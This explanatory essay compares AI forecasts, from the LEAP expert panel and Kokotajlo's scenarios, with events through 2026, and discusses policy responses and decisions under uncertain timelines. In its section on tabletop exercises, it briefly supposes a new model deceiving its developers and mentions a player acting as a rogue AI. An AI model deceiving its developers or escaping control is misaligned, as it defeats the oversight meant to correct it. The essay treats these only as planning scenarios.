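FRI started LEAP in June 2025 and plans to survey its members every month for at least three years. The first three rounds included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answered the same questions. Experts receive up to $2,000 a year, with prizes for accuracy, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each round.

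For most quantities, panellists give a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile. Someone whose 25th percentile is 9 and whose 75th is 28 sees a one-in-four chance of a result below 9 and the same chance of one above 28. From these answers, Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

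The people who agreed to take part differed from those FRI had invited. Twenty-eight per cent had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk, compared with 14 per cent of those invited. Only 8 per cent worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18 per cent of those invited. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for these differences, and their main results hardly changed.

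Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and compared its forecasts with events in October 2026. The table combines his figures with those FRI published.

| Quantity | Panel's median forecast | Todd's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Experts 75%, public 50%, by 2030 | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
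| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming | Experts 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | 23% by end of 2026 | At least 33% by early 2026 |
| 80 per cent time horizon | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3, by end of 2026 | 6 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters $90 billion by end of 2026 | – | $100 billion by July 2026 |
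| Working hours assisted by AI | About 4% by end of 2025 | – | 5.7% |

Most of these questions have not formally closed. But the first three are about the best result up to a certain date, so the final figures cannot be lower than the current ones. On FrontierMath, AI passed the experts' forecast for 2030 more than four years early.

FRI's publications support most of Todd's comparison but make some of the forecasting errors look smaller. Todd reports that most people expected AI to reach a time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026, and that it did so in April. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows that experts and superforecasters expected a slightly longer horizon. By 8 May, three days before the survey closed, AI had nearly reached the levels they forecast.

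On the programming test, Todd puts the score at 53 per cent for the end of 2025. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports 33 per cent for GPT-5.2, on a set of questions that changes over time. Both figures are well above the experts' 14 per cent. A commenter on FRI's article noted that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had each solved one but together solved three, so the advance was smaller than it appears from the scores.

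The error about working hours may reflect the low baseline panellists were given rather than a misjudgement of AI progress. FRI told them that AI assisted 2 per cent of working hours in late 2024, but researchers later revised this estimate to 4.1 per cent. Someone who forecast 4 per cent for the end of 2025 was therefore predicting that the share would double, when it probably grew by less than half from the revised estimate.

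A longer-range forecast from the same panel looks too slow, even given what was known at the time. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected AI to reach an 80 per cent time horizon of eight hours in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037. FRI had given them a starting value of 1.5 hours, which would have to double 2.4 times to reach eight hours. At seven months per doubling, the slowest of METR's trends, AI would get there in September 2027.

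### Who was too slow

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, that AI experts did better, and that heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He estimates that developments the company heads expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. The 2022 tournament results fit this ranking, but LEAP's results are less clear. Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to most of LEAP's questions, and superforecasters predicted an earlier date than experts did for the eight-hour time horizon.

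AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked 421 of its followers to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most of those with experience in AI were early in their careers, and half of all respondents expected AI to surpass people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that their median forecasts were close to the results on several benchmarks. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. The forecasts were too high for a test of software repairs (88 per cent, against a result of 80.9) and too low for a cybersecurity test (62 per cent, against a result of 82).

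The same people did worse on events outside the laboratory. They expected three AI companies to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of biological and similar risks to "high", and it did. But they expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6 per cent did.

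People who follow AI closely can forecast results on a well-known benchmark one year ahead fairly accurately, so not everyone underestimated AI. Forecasts are less accurate when they cover several years, a new kind of achievement, or what people outside AI companies will do.

### Why forecasters expected too little

Skilled forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened and adjust slowly, much as Metaculus tells its bots to favour the status quo. This makes their forecasts too low for a technology that improves exponentially. The tournament's no-change rule worked well only because so many of its other questions were about things that barely changed.

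Todd identifies a related mistake in his own forecasts. He had not fully grasped that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large as one from 10 to 20. If a score doubles every few months, it goes from 2 per cent to 4, 8, 16 and then 32. A forecaster who sees only the first step and adds two points each time would expect 10 per cent at the end instead of 32.

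He also thought there might be a large gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. This was reasonable in 2025, when AI had solved only the first kind. It turned out to be wrong in mathematics, where a computer can check each step of a proof, but it could still be right in fields without such a check.

Outdated information made some errors worse. AI Digest's survey gave $4.7 billion as the companies' starting revenue, but part of that figure dated from August 2024, and by December the total was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI estimates that even with the right starting value, people who expected revenue to triple would have forecast only $19.2 billion. Some respondents also misjudged incentives, expecting AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on the cybersecurity test because such scores might bring closer scrutiny.

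### Whether to move today's forecasts earlier

If experts' forecasts have been too late for years, an official might move their dates earlier. In summer 2025 the median expert expected AI to take about five and a half years to reach 75 per cent on FrontierMath, but it took at most 14 months, less than a quarter of that time. Dividing the experts' other expected waiting times by four would move their date for an eight-hour time horizon from 2030 to 2027, roughly the date implied by METR's slowest trend.

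In biology, the same correction, raising forecasts because experts "always underestimate AI", would have made them worse. In late 2025, FRI asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial described earlier, in which novices with AI did no better than novices without it. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that the median forecast was for 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but only 5.2 per cent did. Virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off at 40 per cent, and superforecasters were closest at 16 per cent.

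Forecasters may also have corrected themselves already, in which case adjusting their forecasts again would go too far. Todd says he had fixed his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and was more accurate afterwards. The panel as a whole has changed its views less. FRI asked it twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a "technology of the century" like electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

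Political scientists at Bright Line Watch, who study threats to American democracy, have the opposite problem because their experts have been too pessimistic. They publish both the experts' median and a version corrected for this pessimism, so readers can see how much the correction changes the forecast. AI forecasters could do the same. The evidence supports an upward correction for benchmark scores and time horizons, where the errors are large and mostly in one direction, and where forecasts can be checked against a measured trend. It does not support one for laboratory skills, public concern or the wider economy. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and Todd agrees there has been none.

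### Conditional forecasts

Conditional forecasts separate two questions, since a person can be right about how fast AI improves but wrong about its effects. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), respondents read three descriptions of AI in 2030, gave each a probability, and forecast the economy under each. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Respondents disagreed mostly about the effects of very capable AI, and less about how soon it would arrive.

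The probabilities are easy to misread. LEAP's experts gave a 23 per cent chance that, of three descriptions, the rapid one would be closest to the world in 2030. The online announcement *Introducing LEAP* presented this as the chance that AI would write prize-worthy novels and develop new cures for cancer. A commenter objected that this misreported the question. A respondent can choose the closest description without expecting everything in it to come true.

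FRI used the same approach for cybercrime. Americans reported losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's forecasts:

| Year | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

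The experts expect losses to more than double by 2031 even if AI progress is slow, so a government has reason to strengthen its defences in every scenario. The uncertainty within the rapid scenario is about as large as the difference between scenarios. If progress is rapid, the experts see a one-in-four chance that losses reach $93 billion or more.

These forecasts may again be too low. Losses roughly doubled in the three years to 2025. If they kept doubling every three years, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031, more than the experts' median forecast for rapid progress. Three years is a short period to extrapolate from, and reported losses depend on how many victims go to the FBI. Even so, experts who expect AI to help criminals should explain why they think growth will slow.

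In the second example, a 2025 study of biological risk, FRI asked 46 specialists and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. It then asked how their answers would change under 13 assumptions about what AI could do. FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median specialist put the risk at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

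Most participants thought AI would not match the top team until after 2030. But FRI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 could do so by April 2025, only months after the specialists had answered.

Later evidence suggests that they would not now put the risk at 1.5 per cent. Months after o3 had matched the virologists, Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters about a similar epidemic in 2028, and the median estimate was still 0.3 per cent. It fell to 0.2 per cent after the forecasters heard the results of the laboratory trial. These were partly different kinds of specialist, and the definition of the epidemic had changed a little. But people often expect a distant achievement to change everything, then conclude once it has happened that the test was easier than it looked.

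### Why a conditional forecast does not show cause

The rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent does not mean that success on the test would make an epidemic five times as likely. A condition also gives forecasters information about the kind of world they are in. Suppose that AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, AI has an 80 per cent chance of passing a biology test, and the risk of an epidemic is 2 per cent. If it is slow, the chance of passing is 20 per cent and the risk is 0.4 per cent. Assume that passing the test has no effect on the risk. Then

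P(epidemic | pass) = 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 0.4% = 1.68%,

P(epidemic | fail) = 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0.4% = 0.72%.

The risk is more than twice as high if AI passes, but passing the test does not itself raise the risk. A rule that forced companies to make their models fail it would therefore not prevent epidemics. The cybercrime forecasts have the same limitation. Rapid AI progress might also come with more online trade and more money to steal, so part of the extra $24 billion in 2031 may not come from criminals using AI.

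A randomised trial avoids this problem because it assigns access to AI at random. The trial of novices could therefore measure how AI changed their success rate, but not how a change in that rate would affect the risk of an epidemic, so FRI had to go back to asking people. They thought the risk would be about twice as high if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

Forecasters can better isolate a policy's effect if they hold AI's abilities fixed and change only the policy, as FRI's 2025 study did. The median specialist put the risk at 1.25 per cent if AI allowed half of non-specialists to make an influenza virus, and at 0.4 per cent if there were also strong safeguards on AI models and compulsory checks on orders of synthetic DNA. These estimates are still opinions about the policies' effects, but they address the question a minister has to decide.

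### Threats and tools

LEAP's experts estimated how early AI threats might arrive, which planners need to know. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event happens, the experts see a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Together these forecasts imply a risk of about 16 per cent by 2031, which is high enough to plan for. In their written reasons, panellists most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, which suggests where planners could start.

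Panels are also one of the few ways to compare defences before anyone has tried them. But the fall to 0.4 per cent assumes that the most advanced models stay closed and that their safeguards resist attempts to get around them. Open-weight models now follow closed ones within months, so a health ministry should not count on the first assumption. It would learn more from asking the same specialists what DNA checks could achieve alone.

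Forecasters of new tools should be asked when the tools will work reliably. Karger and colleagues told respondents to count a capability only once AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do now. A panel on treaty inspection could go further and ask when an AI monitor will first find 99 per cent of the violations that a rival team has hidden in a developer's records. No such trial has taken place, so the experts would have no trend to work from, but judges could settle the question without dispute.

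## Forecasting the political response

A ministry that knows when a dangerous capability will arrive still has to guess how other governments, companies and voters will react. Their reaction can decide whether the public gets to use a model, as it did in June 2026. Forecasters have much less practice predicting these reactions than test scores, and some doubt that the same skills apply.

### Nardo's argument

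In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that AI forecasters may lose their edge, or "alpha" in investors' slang. Those with strong records got their edge largely by extending straight lines on logarithmic charts and believing the results even when they sounded like science fiction. Nardo argues that politics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine what happens with AI, and that these have no such lines to extend. For example, no chart shows whether the United States and China will negotiate or race, who most influences President Trump's views on AI, or whom voters will blame if AI takes their jobs.

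Nardo exaggerates in calling politics "dormant" until mid-2026, since ChatGPT had already changed policy in 2023. The claim about forecasters' records is easier to check, because Daniel Kokotajlo has published two detailed scenarios and some of the dates they cover have passed.

### The record of *What 2026 looks like*

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first was true, and continued this way to 2026. He expected reality to diverge quickly from the story. The table compares some of its main claims with what happened.

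| Subject | Claim, with its year in the scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Companies turn text predictors into chatbots (2022) | Right |
| Technical | The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations (2024) | About right |
| Technical | Letting models run longer matters more than making them bigger (2025) | Right |
| Technical | AI matches experts at the game *Diplomacy* (2025) | Happened in 2022 |
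| Technical | AI assistants become useful for serious work (2026) | Right |
| Economic | AI revenue repays training costs within about a year (2023) | Right |
| Economic | New factories ease the chip shortage (2024) | Wrong |
| Political | The US and China fight over chips with export controls (2024) | Right, but the US controls began in 2022 |
| Political | Kamala Harris wins the presidency (2024) | Wrong, though she was the Democratic candidate |
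| Political | AI propaganda becomes widespread and powerful (2024–2026) | Mostly wrong |
| Political | The internet splits into ideological territories (2026) | Wrong |

As Nardo argues, the technical claims in Kokotajlo's scenario did better than the political ones. But the division is less neat than Nardo's lists of hits and misses suggest, because they leave out the chip controls. Kokotajlo foresaw this major government policy but placed it too late, in mid-2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* dates the controls to late 2022.

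*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) independently checks 35 claims about 2022 to 2024. The grader judged 19 completely right, nine partly right and seven wrong, and thought that technical claims seemed to do better than those about society. The grader spent only about an hour on the scoring and relied mostly on intuition. Five of the seven errors were about 2024, the most distant year and also the one in which the story turned to propaganda. The longer forecasting horizon may therefore explain some of the errors that look political.

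Kokotajlo discussed the propaganda forecast with Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. In 2021 he had seen technology companies openly favouring the left in their moderation decisions. He assumed that they would use AI to do more of this and that conservatives would build separate networks. Instead, companies became less willing to take sides, and some began to support Trump. Unlike chip production, company policy might change because people dislike the trend.

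Kokotajlo's forecast was less wrong about AI's ability to persuade. By mid-2026, researchers had found that AI models could outperform expert debaters at persuasion, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Kokotajlo seems to have been wrong mainly about who would use this ability and what effect it would have, though even that is uncertain because the people who run networks of fake accounts do not publish their results.

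### *AI 2027* and China's laboratories

Kokotajlo's second scenario, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment, found that measured progress in the first year was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted and that most of the descriptive claims were on schedule. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a forecast of $18 billion. But the chapters on 2025 contain almost no politics, so these grades are little evidence for or against Nardo's claim.

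The largest political forecast, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, was that China's leader would begin to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. Companies would start sharing information at once, and over the next year the best researchers would join a group led by one company. The group would already be using almost half of China's AI computing power, and over 80 per cent of new chips would go to a special zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

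Nardo points out that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, three leading Chinese developers, still compete independently. The full merger is not due until mid-2027, and outsiders might not notice companies secretly sharing information. But their continued competition is hard to reconcile with a single group controlling almost half of the country's AI computing power.

*AI 2027* also depicts the US Defense Department quietly expanding its contracts with the leading AI company in late 2026, slowed only by bureaucracy. In reality, the Pentagon and Anthropic fought a legal battle. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that a directive on 5 June required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology.

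The scenario's most important political error about 2026 may be that its American company releases new models that year without government interference. A reader who planned around the scenario would have prepared for a Chinese merger and been surprised by the directive that took Claude Fable 5 offline. Graders who check only the claims a forecaster made will miss omissions like this.

Nardo also argues that forecasts are getting vaguer because politics matters more. In 2021 Kokotajlo, working mostly alone, described one future five years ahead. In 2025, with a team and months of work, he gave wide ranges of dates and two endings. The endings depend on whether people choose to slow down, which supports Nardo. But the team gives a technical reason for its growing uncertainty after 2026: AI starts to speed up AI research.

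The two scenarios support a weaker version of Nardo's argument. They share a lead author, and the failed claims about propaganda, censorship and a divided internet are all part of one story, so those claims count as roughly one large error. Kokotajlo was better at predicting what governments would care about, such as chips, than when they would act or what they would do.

### When a government will restrict a release

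Expert panels can give probabilities for political events if the organisers can define those events. In LEAP's ninth survey, experts forecast when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25 per cent chance by 2028, 50 per cent by 2030 and 75 per cent by 2034. Superforecasters also gave 50 per cent by 2030. If "by 2028" means by the end of that year, the experts' first figure is equivalent to about an 11 per cent chance each year.

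Two days after the survey closed on 10 June 2026, the US government issued its directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that the directive did not count, because the question was about a model's release and these models were already out. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, so the same order would probably have met the condition if the government had issued it four days earlier.

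In a later case, by contrast, the government acted before a model's public release, but it made a request instead of giving an order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that OpenAI planned a limited release of GPT-5.6. The company gave the model to a small group of trusted partners the next day and announced a wide release in July.

| Government action | Before public release? | Compulsory? | Effect on the public |
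|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order on testing, 2 June | Yes | No | None at first |
| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | No | Yes | No access to Fable 5 until 1 July |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6, late June | Yes | No | No access until July |

None of the three was both compulsory and before release. The institute said it would watch whether government actions on GPT-5.6 and related models met its criteria. The term "safety grounds" could also cause disputes, because the June directive cited national security.

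The experts' written reasons were in some ways more useful than their dates. Experts who expected a restriction to come late argued that companies would hold back voluntarily, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than its release. Both arguments fit the events of June well. But an official who read "50 per cent by 2030" as the date when governments would start to interfere would have been surprised within days.

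Organisers could reduce this problem by asking several questions:

1. When will a government order a company not to release a model?
2. When will a company delay a release at a government's request?
3. When will a government's action keep the public from using a frontier model for at least a week, whether before or after its release?

A hospital or software company that depends on the model cares most about the third question, and the answer would have been June 2026. But judges may never learn of private requests. They would have similar trouble with a question about which models the executive order covers, because the threshold is classified, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes.

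Very precise wording can also mislead readers. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* proposes asking whether US law will require four things by the end of 2028: independent tests for a dangerous capability, a ban on releasing models that have it unless they pass further checks, an audit of whether users can still access the capability, and an audit of the model's security against theft. If each requirement has a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four is only 24 per cent (0.7⁴). A reader who sees only that figure could conclude that regulation is unlikely, even though the first requirement has a 70 per cent chance.

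The same article argues that predicting near-term policy would force people who worry about AI to think harder about politics, or at least expose their blind spots. Forecasters could build a track record on policy this way, as they have on benchmarks. The AI Futures Project made a start in January 2026 by including public opinion in its survey about the year ahead.

### Role-play exercises

In a tabletop exercise, different people play actors such as a president, a company and a rival country. Organisers describe a situation, give each player a role, and work out with them what happens after each round. The players decide how to react to one another, whereas a survey respondent has to imagine all of those reactions.

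The AI Futures Project runs a tabletop exercise based on its scenarios. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, advertises a session that begins in January 2028, when an American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee and codes as well as the company's best engineers. Players represent the US government, the company's leaders, its safety team, China, the press and the public, and play through the following months as AI advances faster and faster. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a similar session with a dozen players, whose roles included a US president and a chief of staff. One player represented everyone who works on AI safety, and the writer played a rogue AI.

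Suppose the safety team finds signs that the new model is deceiving its developers. The team can tell the company's leaders, who might inform the president or keep quiet because China is catching up. The president can act only on what the other players reveal. If she orders a pause, China's player has to decide whether she means it. The organisers set the pace of AI progress in advance, so the exercise works like a conditional forecast of how people would react to it.

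The longest-running exercise is probably Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe what its facilitators saw in 43 games over four years. Players usually form four teams that represent governments and technology companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that a race between the companies generally develops, and that they stress safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. Governments that think they are losing sometimes attack to stop the leader from deploying its AI.

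Gruetzemacher and colleagues report the facilitators' experience and did not test whether the games predict real decisions. A pattern across 43 games may reflect the rules or the kind of people who play. Players can also order a military strike without risking anyone's life. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and still appears to have made a mistake about China, although it is unclear which parts of the story the exercises influenced.

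Organisers could properly test whether crisis games help predict how governments respond. In May 2026, for example, they could have given several groups an invented crisis in which outsiders get around a new model's safeguards, and recorded whether any group chose export controls. After enough real crises, they could compare the players' choices with what governments did and with forecasts from people who had not played.

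The case for using exercises to improve plans is stronger, though also largely untested. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing Cabinet members in an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes American exercises in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads the discussion. In another American exercise, about Chinese AGI, participants struggled to verify intelligence and choose a proportionate response, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*. Officials who discover that they have nobody to verify such intelligence have learned something useful, even if that crisis never happens. To measure the benefit, organisers could have outsiders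 grade emergency plans without knowing which teams had taken part in an exercise.

Kokotajlo recommends something similar, which he calls "scenario scrutiny", for written proposals. He told Lawfare that many ambitious plans for AI fail when someone works through them step by step. His team's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes a verified deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. He acknowledges that it assumes the government follows the team's advice. The scenario can therefore show whether the plan is coherent, but it does not predict that anyone will adopt it.

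### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasters may also influence the politics they are trying to predict. 80,000 Hours estimates that about a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks. Video versions got millions of views. Rodriguez and Cox count Vice President JD Vance among its readers. When an interviewer asked him in 2025 about pausing AI development, Vance worried that China would not pause too. The scenario had brought the danger of losing control of AI to a senior official's attention, but it also describes a race with China, and readers can take either as the main lesson.

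A simple formula shows the difficulty for forecasters. Suppose that a disaster has a 60 per cent chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and that governments take more precautions the higher the published probability *p* is. The actual probability might then be

q = 0.6 − 0.4p.

If the forecaster publishes a risk of 60 per cent, governments react and the risk falls to 36 per cent, so the forecast was too high. Only a forecast of about 43 per cent matches the risk that remains after governments respond to it. But publishing 43 per cent prompts a weaker response than publishing 60 per cent, so the remaining risk is higher, at about 43 per cent instead of 36.

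A conditional forecast avoids the dilemma by giving separate figures for action and inaction. Nardo notes that the AI Futures Project assumes a political response in its models instead of predicting one. This is reasonable as long as readers understand that the dates depend on that assumption, but it would mislead anyone who took the assumption for a prediction of what governments will do.

Experiments suggest that ordinary people react less to the dates in AI forecasts than forecasters might expect. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many jobs, each with a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the fourth read no forecast. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that earlier dates generally did not increase worry about job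 loss or support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Compared with the group that read no forecast, the three forecast groups combined were more concerned about unemployment but did not differ in which policies they wanted.

Only the 2060 date significantly increased worry by itself. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) suggests that this date may have seemed more credible. If so, campaigners who stress the earliest plausible date could persuade fewer people. But the participants read one short text about jobs, two years before the events of 2026, and officials who receive repeated briefings may react differently. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes experiments with more than 10,000 people in which warnings about catastrophe did raise concern, although people worried more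 about present harms such as bias and disinformation.

### Whether failed alarms reduce trust

If 2027 passes without superhuman AI, officials may ignore the next warning. How much trust a forecaster should lose depends on what they predicted. Suppose an official thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be good or bad. When a good forecaster gives an event a 30 per cent chance, it happens 30 per cent of the time, and when a bad one does, it happens 5 per cent of the time. If the event does not happen, the probability that the forecaster is good becomes

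(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 42 per cent.

One miss should therefore reduce trust only slightly, while three would reduce the probability to 29 per cent. If the event happens, the probability rises to 86 per cent. This works only if the official remembers that the forecast was 30 per cent. Someone who remembers *AI 2027* as a promise about the year 2027 will consider it a complete failure, despite the team's later corrections.

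Forecasters who keep quiet to protect their reputation also risk losing trust, because officials may later ask why nobody warned them. Kokotajlo told Collier that some people, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, had expected AGI too early, but he considers them a small minority compared with those who dismissed it as science fiction for years.

A warning that works can look like a false alarm. If banks repair the weaknesses a forecaster warned about, there may be no attack, and the forecaster will seem to have exaggerated. Forecasters can protect themselves by writing down beforehand what they expect if the banks act and if the banks do not. Anyone can then check which forecast applies.

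## Acting on an uncertain date

Whether a bank that receives such a warning should act now or wait until it knows more depends on when the threat will arrive and how long the defence takes to put in place. Lead times vary enormously. The US Commerce Department forced Claude Fable 5 offline within hours, whereas the EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect more than four years after the first draft of the AI Act. Amodei (2026) complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI can go from an amusement to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses in the years that Congress may need to pass a law.

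A forecast should change a decision only if another plausible forecast would make a different choice better. A bank that can install a free security update in an afternoon should do so whatever the forecast. Decisions about slower and more expensive measures do depend on the forecast, but usually only on the part that covers a few particular months.

### A safeguard that takes a year to build

Suppose a safeguard takes 12 months to build and the ministry responsible will next review its plans in 6 months. The safeguard will be ready in month 12 if the ministry starts now, or in month 18 if it starts after the review.

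| When the threat arrives | If the ministry starts now | If it waits for the review |
|---|---|---|
| Before month 12 | Not ready | Not ready |
| Between months 12 and 18 | Ready | Not ready |
| After month 18 | Ready | Ready |

Waiting loses full protection only if the threat arrives between months 12 and 18. Let *p* be the chance of that, *D* the loss that the safeguard would prevent, and *c* the extra cost of starting now. Starting now pays if

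p × D > c.

If waiting carries a 20 per cent chance of a loss of 100, and starting now costs an extra 10, starting now is worthwhile because it avoids an expected loss of 20. It would stop being worthwhile if the chance fell below 10 per cent.

The extra cost is smaller than the price of the safeguard. For example, the project might spend 20 in its first six months, with a 50 per cent chance that the review then finds it unnecessary. The ministry would waste 20 half the time, or 10 on average. It would spend the rest only if the review confirmed the need, as it would have after waiting.

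| Change to the example | Expected loss avoided | Extra cost | Start now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10 | Yes |
| The chance is 5% | 5 | 10 | No |
| The chance is 2%, but the loss is 1,000 | 20 | 10 | Yes |
| The safeguard prevents only half the loss | 10 | 10 | Break-even |
| Starting now costs an extra 30 | 20 | 30 | No |
| The review is in 3 months, at the same extra cost | 10 | 10 | Break-even |

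The last row assumes that the threat is equally likely to arrive in each month of the period. An earlier review makes waiting safer because it shortens the time the ministry would be unprotected.

The example also assumes that the safeguard takes exactly 12 months and that a half-built one is useless. If the project runs six months late, the ministry needs the forecast for months 18 to 24 instead. The formula also ignores that starting now can shorten the ministry's exposure. A threat arriving in month 9 would leave it exposed for three months if it started straight away and nine if it waited. The formula treats a 20 per cent chance of losing 100 as equivalent to a certain loss of 20, but a ministry that could not recover from the loss should start at a lower probability of the threat arriving.

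A median date is not enough to decide whether the ministry should start now. One forecaster might be sure that the threat will arrive between months 20 and 28, while another thinks it equally likely to arrive in any month of the next four years. Both would have a median of month 24. Under the first forecast, there is no chance that the threat will arrive in months 12 to 18, so the ministry can wait. Under the second, the chance is 12.5 per cent, which is just enough to justify starting now.

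An earlier forecast can also weaken the case for a slow safeguard. If the threat will almost certainly arrive in month 6, a ministry should look for a safeguard it can finish in five months, even if it is less effective. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) applies this reasoning to AI safety workers. He puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development, and argues that most nontechnical people in the field should drop strategies that are unlikely to produce results within 6 to 12 months. He suggests that they press the leading companies or California's government for a slowdown instead. But a median of early 2028 leaves a 50 per cent chance that superintelligence arrives later, which could give slower work time to succeed, so it would make sense for only some people to switch.

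Ministries can often avoid an all-or-nothing choice by dividing a project into stages. Writing a specification, finding a site and getting legal permission may take half the time but little of the money. If those steps cost an extra 2 instead of 10, the ministry should begin them at any chance above 2 per cent. Amodei describes much recent AI safety policy similarly. Because advocates could not persuade most policymakers to do more, they pushed for measures that would keep options open or allow a fast reaction later, such as transparency laws and data collection on jobs.

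### Policies that depend on timing and policies that do not

Sarma and colleagues at RAND sort policies by how much they depend on when advanced AI arrives. Some are worth having on any timeline, including technical experts in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense only if advanced AI is coming soon, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it is not. The RAND researchers want officials to state their assumptions about timing openly, so that they know which policies to reconsider when the evidence changes.

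They also recommend different signals for different kinds of policy:

| Policy | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When a model demonstrates a dangerous capability, before its release | A model that can help design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists |
| Research, infrastructure and training | Continuously | These take years to mature, and stopping and restarting is expensive |
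| Jobs and wages | When economic effects appear | Governments can measure job losses and adjust their response |

A government can wait for job losses before it pays out support, but it has to build the system beforehand. Better unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs all need years of legislative and administrative work.

RAND's reviewers take seriously the argument that preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much. If advanced AI comes late, a government that prepared early still has experts and tests it can use. The reviewers also give the counterargument that premature rules can favour large companies that can afford lawyers, discourage open-source development and hold back defensive uses of AI. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the research that never happened. Taken to extremes, the argument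 for preparing early could justify almost any precaution, because a big enough *D* in the formula above makes any *p* sufficient.

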